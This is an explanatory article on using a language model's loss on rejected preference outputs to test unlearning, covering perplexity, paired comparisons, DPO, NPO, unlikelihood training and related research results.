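# Measuring a language model's loss on unwanted outputs as a test of unlearning

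## What does it mean to measure a model's loss on unwanted outputs?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It can do this for text it did not write, so anyone with access to the probabilities can compute how likely the model was to produce a given sentence. The loss, or negative log-likelihood, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so less probable text has a higher loss. Developers train models by lowering the loss on text they want the model to imitate. Researchers can also train a model on people's judgements of its outputs, compute the loss on the outputs that people rejected, and take a rise as a sign that the model has "unlearned" whatever was wrong with them.

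### From next-token probabilities to a loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four possible continuations of "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

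To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. To score an existing text, the program uses the same distributions but draws nothing. It supplies the prompt and reads off the probability of the response's actual first token. It then appends that token, however improbable, and reads off the probability of the next one. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice of always supplying the true preceding text "teacher forcing".

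The probability of the whole response is the product of these token probabilities. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *n* tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The prompt is a condition here, and its own tokens contribute nothing to the product. Since every factor is at most one, the product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer, and it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Three quantities follow:

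- The total loss is −ln p(y | x), the sum of −ln of each token's probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.
- The per-token loss is the total divided by *n*.
- The perplexity is *e* raised to the per-token loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among five equally likely tokens at every step.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a rejected response. After some training, the first probability falls to 0.05 and the other two don't change.

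| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First token: probability (loss) | 0.5 (0.69) | 0.05 (3.00) |
| Second token: probability (loss) | 0.2 (1.61) | 0.2 (1.61) |
| Third token: probability (loss) | 0.8 (0.22) | 0.8 (0.22) |
| Probability of the response | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Total loss, in nats | 2.53 | 4.83 |
| Per-token loss, in nats | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| Perplexity | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The response is now ten times less probable, so the total loss has risen by 2.30 nats, the natural logarithm of ten. The per-token loss has nearly doubled, even though only the first token became less probable. Given that token, the model assigns the rest of the response the same probability as before.

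The length of a response also affects how visible a change in loss is. If the same fall in the first token's probability occurred in a response of 300 tokens, the total loss would again rise by 2.30 nats, but the per-token loss would rise by less than 0.01, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Conversely, a rise of 0.01 nats on each of 300 tokens adds up to 3 nats, although no single token has moved noticeably. The change in total loss measures how much rarer this exact response has become. Per-token loss allows comparison between responses of different lengths, which is why Jurafsky and Martin recommend a measure normalised by length.

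They also warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so scores from models with different tokenizers are hard to compare. This matters a good deal when comparing the losses of different companies' models, but little when comparing one model before and after feedback training, provided the tokenizer stays the same.

The loss also may not reflect how often users see an unwanted output, because it is normally calculated from the distribution that softmax produces, whereas many systems reshape that distribution before sampling from it. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while the probability of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and then to roughly zero. A response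 with a probability of 0.08 will therefore appear in about eight of every hundred samples at a temperature of 1, but possibly far more or less often at another setting.

### Where the unwanted outputs come from

The texts in the test usually come from preference data. A typical record contains a prompt and two responses. A person or a judging model chose one, called the preferred output, over the other, called the non-preferred output. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) adapts examples from a public dataset. One prompt asks what malaria is. The preferred output quotes a definition from a public health agency, and the non-preferred output reads "I don't know what malaria is." Another prompt asks whether garlic helps with colds, and the non-preferred output describes garlic as possibly one of the best natural antibiotics.

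Neither of the rejected responses is dangerous, and the first is not obviously false. "Non-preferred" means only that a response was ranked below one particular alternative. The admission of ignorance about malaria lost to a good answer, but it might well have been preferred to a confident wrong one. The data also doesn't include which feature of a response led to its rejection, so anyone who describes the "pattern" behind a set of rejected outputs has already interpreted the data.

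Feedback training is any training that uses judgements of outputs. These judgements can be of several kinds, and the quality of the unwanted outputs they yield varies considerably from one kind to another.

Rankings are the most familiar source of non-preferred responses. An annotator may compare two responses directly or rank a longer list, which developers then split into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and the second-place response is non-preferred in one of them and preferred in two. A researcher who collects every response that lost a comparison will therefore include some that annotators preferred to most of the alternatives.

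An annotator can score each response on its own, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness or honesty, without comparing it to another. Developers can convert the scores into preference pairs afterwards. The simplest score is a yes-or-no verdict. Jurafsky and Martin note that language models now make many of these judgements. In UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset, GPT-4 ranked responses written by other models.

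The main argument for written comments, given in *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, is that numbers and rankings do not capture in detail what is wrong with an output. But written comments take about three times as long to produce as comparisons, according to a finding reported in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected both comparisons and comments. A model wrote three summaries of each of several thousand Reddit posts. Annotators chose the better of two and described the most important shortcoming of the third, such as a missing point or a factual error. A model then used the comment to rewrite the third summary. When the researchers selected the best of five rewrites, evaluators preferred it to the original 69.1%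 of the time. The annotator criticised the original summary on its own, so it becomes a non-preferred output only when someone compares it with the rewrite, and even then evaluators don't always prefer the rewrite.

Annotators also often disagree about ordinary comparisons. On a selected sample of the paired summaries, the annotators in that project agreed with one another 70% of the time and with the researchers 81% of the time. Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Another annotator would therefore have chosen some of the "rejected" summaries in such a dataset, and there is no obvious reason to want a model to unlearn those.

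### The reference model

A loss of 4.83 nats is hard to interpret on its own, because a clumsy response may have been improbable from the start, and a long one has a high total loss merely because it is long. The useful measure is the change in loss from a baseline, usually the reference model, which is the model before feedback training.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a study that trains models on prompts containing negations, uses the standard comparison, which is the log-probability of a response under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The change in loss is the same number with the opposite sign. In the three-token example, the difference in log-probability is −2.30, so the loss is 2.30 nats higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training on preference pairs, builds its objective from these differences.

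Developers often use the reference model during training as well. A model trained only to maximize ratings will typically lose much of what it learned from its original training text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, so developers add a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from the reference model. Two developers who use identical feedback but choose penalties of different strengths can end up with different changes in the loss on the same rejected outputs.

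### Why score text that nobody wants?

Scoring a model on old rejected outputs has practical advantages as a test of whether it still misbehaves. It seems less direct than the obvious test, which is to let the model write and check the results.

Measuring a model's loss on rejected outputs uses text that already exists, so researchers don't have to generate new outputs, and they don't have to pay annotators or run a second model to judge them. They can reuse the same rejected outputs after every round of training.

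The loss is also exact for the text in question because it is computed directly from the model's probabilities, whereas an estimate from sampling varies from one batch to the next. Suppose training halves the probability of a short response from 0.08 to 0.04. A researcher who draws twenty samples from each model has about a 19% chance of never seeing the response from the old model and a 44% chance of never seeing it from the new one. A batch without the response would hardly distinguish the two models. The loss on the response rises by 0.69 nats, with no sampling error.

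The advantage is even larger for responses of realistic length. A 100-token response with a per-token loss of 1 nat has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. No feasible number of samples would reproduce it word for word, before or after training, but we can still tell from the loss whether it has become ten times or a thousand times rarer.

That last case also shows a weakness of the measurement. If a model was never going to write a particular response again, making that response a thousand times rarer has no direct effect on anyone who uses the model. The result matters only to the extent that the response represents others like it, such as paraphrases, similar answers to different prompts, or the same mistake in another setting. The measurement is exact only for the response tested.

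### Two meanings of "unlearning"

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different results. Suppression means that the model produces the unwanted pattern less often, whether or not it still contains what it needs to produce it. Removal means that the model no longer contains what it needs and would have to learn the pattern again from scratch. A model that once gave detailed advice on embezzlement and now declines has at least suppressed the pattern. If a few training examples bring the advice back in full, the pattern had not been removed.

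The looser meaning of "unlearning" is well established. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) reported "unlearning" toxicity from GPT-2 based on sampled text. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, contrast their goal for language models with the stricter one of earlier work on unlearning. That work mostly concerned classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and aimed for a model that behaves just like one retrained from scratch without the offending data. Yao, Xu and Liu want the response to a harmful prompt to differ as much as possible from the harmful response on record, and they accept meaningless strings of characters as a success. They chose this goal partly because retraining a large language model is too expensive, so there is no retrained model to compare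 against, and the original training data are often inaccessible.

The stricter standard is close to removal but not identical to it. A model retrained without certain harmful texts might still be able to produce similar ones using what it learned from the rest of its training data. Matching that model would erase the texts' influence, but the ability to produce the pattern could remain.

When the ideal comparison is out of reach, the loss is an appealing substitute because anyone can compute it in minutes. Yao and colleagues observe that for classifiers, the loss on the data to be forgotten is often a strong indicator of how well unlearning has worked. They doubt that this holds for language models, which have vastly more possible outputs than a classifier has categories.

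Suppose that after feedback training, a model's loss on the rejected outputs is higher than the reference model's. The inference under test is that the model has therefore unlearned the pattern behind those outputs. If "unlearned" means that the pattern is suppressed, the inference holds only if the scored texts represent all the other ways the model could produce the pattern, including those no annotator ever saw. If it means that the pattern is removed, the inference also requires that a model that assigns the pattern a low probability has lost the means of producing it.

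## How is the test carried out, and which comparisons does it need?

The test needs a file of rejected outputs and access to the probabilities of the reference model and the trained model. The computation is simple. The main difficulty is choosing the texts, because the same pair of models can show a large rise in loss, a small one or none, depending on which texts the researcher scores.

### The procedure

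1. Collect held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in the feedback training, each with a rejected output.
2. Compute the loss of each rejected output under the reference model and again under the trained model.
3. For each output, subtract the reference model's loss from the trained model's loss.
4. Report the mean of these differences together with their spread.
5. Do the same for comparison texts: preferred outputs, unrelated text and paraphrases of the rejected outputs.

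A positive difference in step 3 means that the output has become less probable.

Both models must receive exactly the same input in step 2. Chat models are trained on prompts with special markers around them, and leaving the markers out can give any response a low probability. Some training methods also put written feedback in the prompt, and the loss then depends on whether the test prompt includes feedback too.

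Subtracting text by text matters because losses usually vary far more between texts than between models. Suppose four rejected outputs have losses of 40, 120, 310 and 85 nats under the reference model, and 43, 122, 316 and 86 nats after training. The average loss rises from 138.75 to 141.75 nats, but the losses have a standard deviation of about 120 nats under each model. From the averages alone, the 3-nat gap could be due to chance. The paired differences are 3, 2, 6 and 1 nats. Their mean is also 3 nats, but their standard deviation is only 2.2, and all four are positive.

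The standard deviation measures how much the changes vary between texts. Dividing it by the square root of the number of texts gives the standard error, which measures how precisely the researcher knows the mean. With 500 texts and a standard deviation of 20 nats, the standard error is 0.9 nats. A mean rise of 3 nats would then be fairly reliable, even though a large minority of the rejected outputs had probably become more likely. This calculation assumes independent texts. The lowest of four ranked responses is the rejected output in three pairs, so counting pairs instead of distinct responses makes the mean look more precise than it is.

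An early example of the measurement comes from *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a model that answers questions about images to rely more on the picture and less on what was common in its training text. They used the annotated answers from about 168,000 existing records as preferred outputs. To get rejected outputs, they either added noise to the model's representation of the image, which led it to describe common objects that weren't there, or prompted its language component to insert plausible errors into a good answer.

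They trained with a variant of DPO and plotted the log-probability of the preferred and rejected outputs, averaged over every 100 training steps, with error bars showing the standard deviation. The rejected outputs became steadily less probable, while the probability of the preferred ones stayed roughly the same.

Pi and colleagues concluded that training had suppressed the bias towards common but wrong answers. The curves are consistent with that, but they cover the outputs used in training, not paraphrases or unrelated text. A separate check of the model's own writing is better evidence. The share of image descriptions with invented objects fell from 45.9% to 31.9% in the smaller of their two models.

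### Choices that change the answer

#### Total or per-token loss

Suppose the loss on a 20-token rejected output rises by 4 nats, while the loss on a 400-token one falls by 8. The mean change in total loss is −2 nats, so the rejected outputs seem to have become more probable. Per token, the changes are +0.2 and −0.02 nats, which average +0.09, so the outputs seem to have become less probable. Both calculations are correct, but averaging total losses gives long texts more influence, while averaging per-token losses weights every text equally.

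*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, uses the average log-probability per token to measure a model's confidence. Reporting the total log-probability as well takes no extra work, and if the two measures give different results, that is a reason to look at the results by output length.

#### Training pairs or held-out pairs

Many published curves are measured on training examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on 5,000 examples and then tracking 500 of them, with several typical responses to each prompt. This is a sensible way to study how each update changes a model. But as a test of unlearning, it doesn't show whether the model has learned anything general, because training may have lowered the probability of those particular strings and little else.

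Testing on held-out prompts as well shows how much of the effect is specific to the training texts. If the loss rises by 12 nats on rejected outputs from the training set but by only 1 nat on held-out ones, most of the effect is specific to the training texts. Researchers have to split the dataset by prompt, because splitting it by pair can put the same response in both the training and test sets.

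#### Who wrote the rejected outputs

Rejected outputs may come from the reference model, another model or people. In the last two cases, the reference model may never have been likely to produce them, and a rise in loss then has little bearing on its behaviour. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* also warns about "easy negatives", rejected outputs that need little further correction. DPO's push against them can remain disproportionately large and noisy, so some of the biggest rises in loss may occur on the texts that matter least.

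Using the reference model's own outputs avoids this but introduces a bias. A model's samples are texts to which it assigns relatively high probability, so almost any change to the model will make them less probable on average. The average change in total loss over everything the reference model might write equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Even training on something irrelevant would therefore raise the average loss on the reference model's own outputs. A rise on the rejected outputs is evidence of unlearning only if it exceeds the rise on outputs from the same model that nobody rejected.

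The source of the rejected outputs also affects what the model learns. When Pi and colleagues used the model's ordinary answers as rejected outputs, its score on a benchmark of visual questions rose from 31.7 to 32.4, compared with a rise to 34.3 when they used answers to the distorted images.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports experiments that varied the quality of the preferred and rejected outputs separately. The quality of the preferred outputs affected the result much more. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that DPO comes close to imitating the preferred outputs if those outputs stay fixed and the model being trained generates the rejected ones. A higher loss on rejected outputs could then be mostly a side effect of that imitation.

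#### A few extreme texts

Loss has no upper limit, so one text can dominate an average. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats on 99 rejected outputs and by 200 nats on one, the mean rise is 2.1 nats, although the loss has barely changed on 99% of the sample. The outlier might be a very long response, a corrupted record or a text containing one token that the trained model now almost never produces.

The median in this example is 0.1 nats, which represents the typical text much better than the mean does. Researchers can report both, along with the share of outputs whose loss rose. That share is 100% here, so it would not reveal the problem without the median.

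### Comparison texts

The most obvious comparison is with the loss on the preferred outputs to the same prompts. The margin is the loss on the rejected output minus the loss on the preferred one, so it changes by the difference between the two rises. If the loss rises by 10 nats on the rejected output and by 8 on the preferred one, the margin widens by only 2 nats, and both outputs become much less likely. Such cases are common enough that *Rethinking DPO* (2025) cites seven papers from 2024 on DPO's failure to promote preferred responses effectively.

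Measuring the loss on unrelated text shows whether the change in loss is specific to the feedback. For this comparison, a different answer to the same prompt helps to detect a shift away from one type of answer, and ordinary prose on another subject helps to detect whether the model has become worse at predicting text in general. If the loss rises as much on news articles as on rejected outputs, the feedback has probably taught the model nothing specific about those outputs.

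A paraphrase repeats the fault in different words. For the rejected answer that described garlic as possibly one of the best natural antibiotics, a paraphrase might be "Few natural remedies kill bacteria as well as garlic does." If the loss rises on the original sentence but not on the paraphrase, the model is still as likely as before to make the same claim in other words. Scoring a text that corrects the claim but keeps most of the original wording also helps. If the loss rises on this corrected text, that would suggest that training had penalised the wording or the subject instead of the mistake.

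Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used several of these comparisons in one experiment. They followed four responses to each of 64 prompts:

- a preferred response, written by GPT-4o;
- a rejected response, also by GPT-4o;
- an independent response by GPT-4o, which a person curated to ensure that it differed in meaning and style from the other two;
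- a "correlated" response, which the researchers made by hand from the preferred one, using synonyms, paraphrase and changes of punctuation.

They measured the change in log-probability after a single DPO update. In one condition, they updated the model on each pair separately, starting from the same weights every time. The preferred response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, while the independent response hardly changed. The reworded version of the preferred response also became more probable, although it wasn't in the training pair.

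In the other condition, they made one update using all the pairs together, and many of the preferred responses became less probable. The researchers plotted the distribution of changes for each type of response. An average alone would not show how many responses had moved in the unwanted direction.

Kim and colleagues had also derived what a single update should do if responses did not affect one another. A response should become more probable if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the current model implies. At the start of DPO, the model implies that either response in a pair has a 50% chance of winning. The preferred response has won its only comparison, so its probability should rise. The rejected response has lost its only comparison, so its probability should fall. The probability of a response that appears in no comparison should not change.

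The single-pair results matched this prediction except for the reworded response. The researchers attribute that exception, and part of the fall in preferred responses, to updates carrying over between responses with similar meanings.

Their experiment covers only one update, and the reworded text is a version of the preferred response, so it doesn't show whether a penalty on a rejected output extends to its paraphrases. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They trained small coding models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,500 examples and scored every response for 500 of them after each 100 updates. For a task about correct code, they added programs similar to the preferred response and others similar to the rejected one.

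DPO lowered the probability of every type of response tracked, and lowered it most for the rejected programs and their variants. The effect therefore extended beyond the exact wording of the rejected programs. But the variants answered prompts from the training set, so the result does not show that the effect would extend to new prompts.

### Reading the results

The table gives the main combinations. "Up" means a rise in loss that is large compared with its standard error, and "flat" means no clear change.

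| Rejected outputs | Paraphrases of them | Preferred outputs | Unrelated text | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Those exact wordings have become rarer. The same fault in other words is about as probable as before. |
| Up | Up | Flat or down | Flat | The pattern has become less probable in the forms tested. This is the best evidence for suppression that the loss can offer. |
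| Up | Up | Up, but by less | Flat | The margin has widened, but preferred outputs have become rarer too, which is likelihood displacement. Other outputs have gained probability. |
| Up | Up | Up by as much | Flat | The model has moved away from this whole type of answer, good and bad alike. |
| Up | Up | Up | Up | The model's predictions have changed in general, perhaps because training damaged it. Only a rise beyond that on unrelated text could reflect the feedback. |
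| Flat or down | Any | Any | Any | The loss gives no sign that the model has unlearned these outputs. |

When comparisons are missing, a result often has several possible explanations. The curves from Pi and colleagues include no paraphrases, so they could fit either of the first two rows. Yin and colleagues tracked the loss only on answers to training prompts, and it rose on all of them. That rise might be likelihood displacement or a general change, and only measuring the loss on unrelated text could show which.

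### A wider margin is not a correct ranking

All these readings concern changes from the reference model. A rejected output can become much less probable and still be more probable than the preferred one, if the initial gap was large enough. Ranking accuracy measures the resulting order directly, as the share of pairs for which the trained model assigns the preferred output at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

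Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the feedback-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. These were open models of that period, such as Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr. On one dataset, four of them ranked 40 to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance.

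Part of the explanation is that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. With per-token probabilities, the same four models scored 53 to 54%. It isn't clear that this figure is fairer, because nobody knows how to sample from a model according to its length-normalised probabilities, as Chen and colleagues point out.

The researchers also tracked the model's rankings during DPO training. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

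The arithmetic of DPO explains much of this. For each pair, DPO minimises

−ln σ(β × change in margin),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant that the developer sets. At the start the margin has not changed, so this objective is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model finds the rejected output 10 nats more probable than the preferred one. Correcting the ranking requires the margin to widen by 10 nats, which brings the objective down to 0.31. If the rejected output starts 50 nats ahead, the objective has to fall to 0.007. By then the pressure on the pair is only about one seventy-fifth of what it was at the start, so training is likely to stall well before the ranking changes.

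A researcher can allow for this by reporting the change in loss separately for pairs that the reference model ranked correctly and those it ranked wrongly. If nearly all of the rise comes from correctly ranked pairs, training has done little to correct the outputs that most needed it.

Ranking accuracy also has limits as a measure of progress. Chen and colleagues compared it with the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to another model's. The two rose together early in training, but once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

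Later work has tried to change the objective so that it corrects more rankings. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that DPO measures progress from the reference model's starting point, so a wrongly ranked pair can receive a weak training signal after a modest improvement while a correctly ranked pair still receives a strong one. Their method sets a separate target for each pair, with a large target for wrongly ranked pairs and none for those already in order. They report that this improves ranking accuracy. With such an objective, loss should rise more on rejected outputs that the model still ranks above the preferred ones.

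## Which training objectives raise the loss directly?

Several common training objectives contain a term that lowers the probability of chosen texts, so they are meant to raise the loss on those texts. How much the loss rises depends heavily on how the developer wrote the term. Some terms act at full strength however improbable the text becomes, while others weaken as it becomes less probable. We can tell the two kinds apart by the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of each training step.

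### The push on a single token

Take one position in a text, where the model has computed a logit *z* for each token in the vocabulary and the actual next token is *y*. Softmax makes the loss at this position

L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln(Σ_k e^(z_k)).

The first term changes only with the target's own logit, and contributes −1 to its derivative. The second term changes with every logit, and its derivative with respect to z_j is e^(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. The gradient is therefore

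- p_y − 1 for the target token,
- p_j for every other token *j*.

In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, "all", "the", "your" and "that" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the target is "that", the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is −0.92 for "that" and 0.44, 0.33 and 0.15 for the others. Ordinary training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logit of "that" by 0.92 times the step size and lowers the other three. These changes shrink as "that" becomes more probable. When its probability reaches 0.99, its logit rises by only 0.01 times the step size.

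Gradient ascent reverses the sign of each logit's update. It lowers the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and raises the others in proportion to their own probabilities, so tokens that were already likely gain the most. The downward push on the logit of "that" starts at 0.92, reaches 0.999 when the token's probability has fallen to 0.001, and approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as negative feedback turning into positive feedback, because every fall in probability makes the next push slightly stronger.

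The loss can therefore rise without limit. If training could adjust the logits directly with a step size of 0.1, each step would add at least 0.1 nats to the token's loss once the token was very improbable, and a thousand steps would add at least 100. In practice, a training step changes the network's weights, which also determine its predictions for every other text. Because the gradient on the logits does not fade to zero, training can keep damaging those predictions long after the unwanted text has become too improbable to appear.

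### Gradient ascent and collapse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, documented that damage on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They started with Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on all 200 authors and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers could also train a model on only the remaining authors and use it as the ideal result.

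The "forget quality" measure was a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's scores on the forgotten questions had the same distribution as the ideal model's. A p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting, because the test then could not reliably tell the two models apart. A second measure, model utility, covered the remaining authors and general knowledge.

With gradient ascent on 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. With 5% and 10% of the authors, forget quality never reached 0.05. In the 5% task, model utility quickly dropped to zero and the model began to write gibberish. Stopping early can avoid the worst of this, but the right time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern.

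A higher loss does not always mean more unlearning. Gradient ascent was still raising the loss on the forgotten answers when forget quality began to decline. A model that has never seen an invented author's biography would still have only a moderate loss on it, because the biography is plausible English. A loss far above that model's shows that training has gone past the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore concluded that a moderate, stable distance from the reference model on the forgotten texts is better than a large one.

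Developers often add other terms to the objective to limit the damage. Yao, Xu and Liu, for example, combined gradient ascent with training on substitute answers and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text. Such terms do not weaken the gradient ascent on the unwanted text.

### Penalties that fade

Unlikelihood training, an older method, replaces the reversed loss with −ln(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of the unwanted token. This quantity is large when *p* is close to 1 and falls to zero as *p* does, so it has a lower bound. Its derivative with respect to *p* is 1/(1 − p), and the derivative of *p* with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p), so the push on the logit is their product, *p*. The push is 0.08 when *p* is 0.08, compared with 0.92 under gradient ascent, and is almost zero when *p* is 0.001.

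The loss on the unwanted token still has no upper bound, but it rises more and more slowly. If the logits could move freely, each additional nat of loss would take about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed the method to stop models from repeating themselves. At each position they penalised tokens that had already appeared in the text, while training on the true next token as usual. They then let the model write continuations and penalised tokens that belonged to a repeated phrase. When the original model continued unseen passages by always choosing the most likely token, 44.2% of the four-word sequences it produced were repeats. Training with both penalties reduced this to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

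Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for collapse, applies a fading penalty to whole responses. Let *r* be the probability of the unwanted response under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. The NPO loss is

(2/β) ln(1 + r^β),

and its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight of

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

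At the start *r* is 1, so the weight is 1 and the first step is identical to gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the response becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, it is 0.54 after the response's log-probability falls by 10 nats, 0.24 after 20, and about 0.013 after 50. With a smaller β, the weight shrinks more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Because *r* compares whole responses, NPO's push to raise the loss weakens sooner on long ones. If the loss rises by 0.125 nats per token, the log-probability of a 400-token response falls by 50 nats, which leaves it with a weight near zero. The log-probability of a 20-token response falls by only 2.5 nats, and its weight is still 0.88. Differences in per-token loss between long and short outputs after NPO may therefore come partly from the formula.

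Zhang and colleagues analyzed how fast the two methods change a two-class logistic regression model with at least as many dimensions as examples and inputs that barely overlap. They proved that the distance from the initial model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The theorem doesn't cover language models, but the difference matched what they saw on TOFU.

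On the 5% task, only the NPO-based methods achieved a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors did so while preserving most of the model's utility. The researchers also reached the threshold when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55, by increasing the weight of that ordinary training. These results were strong for 2024, but they concern one 7-billion-parameter model and invented facts it had recently learned, which may be easier to remove than a habit spread across its original training data.

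### DPO penalises a difference

Written out in full for a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the DPO loss is

−ln σ(β [ln(p(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)) − ln(p(y_l)/p_ref(y_l))]),

where p_ref is the probability under the reference model. The expression in square brackets is the change in the margin. The gradient has one part that raises the probability of the preferred output and another that lowers the probability of the rejected one, and both have the same weight, β σ(−β × change in margin).

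Only the difference between the two outputs enters the formula. Suppose that training raises the loss on the preferred output by 6 nats and the loss on the rejected output by 18. The margin grows by 12 nats, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26. By the measure that training minimises, this is good progress, even though the preferred output has become about 400 times less probable. Several quite different outcomes earn the same score:

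| Change in loss on preferred output | Change in loss on rejected output | Change in margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 nats | 0 | +12 nats | 0.26 |
| −6 nats | +6 nats | +12 nats | 0.26 |
| +6 nats | +18 nats | +12 nats | 0.26 |
| −17 nats | −5 nats | +12 nats | 0.26 |

In the last row, the rejected output has become more probable. DPO therefore pushes towards a higher loss on rejected outputs but does not require it, and a developer cannot tell from a low DPO loss which row describes their model.

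The weight also slows training as it shrinks. In all four rows it has dropped from 0.05 to 0.023, a little under half its starting value. If the preferred output's probability doesn't change, the weight shrinks in the same proportion as NPO's, since NPO is DPO without the preferred output.

Mao and colleagues argue that this brake works badly on mathematics, where two answers may differ in a single token. In their example, the answers to 3 + 5 share their first five tokens, and then the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The correct answer is 16 times as probable, a gap of 2.8 nats (the paper prints 1.2, the value in base-10 logarithms). Even if the reference model had found both digits equally likely, DPO with β = 0.1 would still push at 86% of its initial strength. Raising the correct digit's probability from 0.8 to 1 would lower its loss by only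 0.22 nats, so almost all further widening of the margin has to come from lowering the wrong digit's probability.

A rejected output can reach a very high loss because the preferred output it is paired with has no room to improve. When the researchers used DPO to train versions of Mistral and Llama 3 on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical answers, accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell sharply.

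### A penalty with feedback in both directions

Their alternative, the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, doesn't need pairs. Ordinary training compares the model's prediction with a target that puts all its weight on the actual token. BNF instead gives the actual token a weight of p/p_ref, capped at 1, and divides the remainder among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. For rejected outputs, training moves the model's prediction away from this target.

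As a rejected token becomes less probable, the target approaches what the model already predicts, and the difference that drives training disappears. Apart from a division by the length of the response, the push on the token's logit is

- p(1 − p_ref)/p_ref when *p* is below p_ref,
- 1 − p when *p* is at or above p_ref.

The push is strongest where training starts and weakens linearly in both directions. The table compares it with the other penalties for a one-token response that the reference model gives a probability of 0.2, with β = 0.1 for NPO.

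| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO | BNF | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

NPO's updates barely weaken as a token's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.002, because that is a drop of only 4.6 nats. On a single token, NPO behaves much like gradient ascent for a long time, whereas BNF has nearly stopped lowering the probability by this point.

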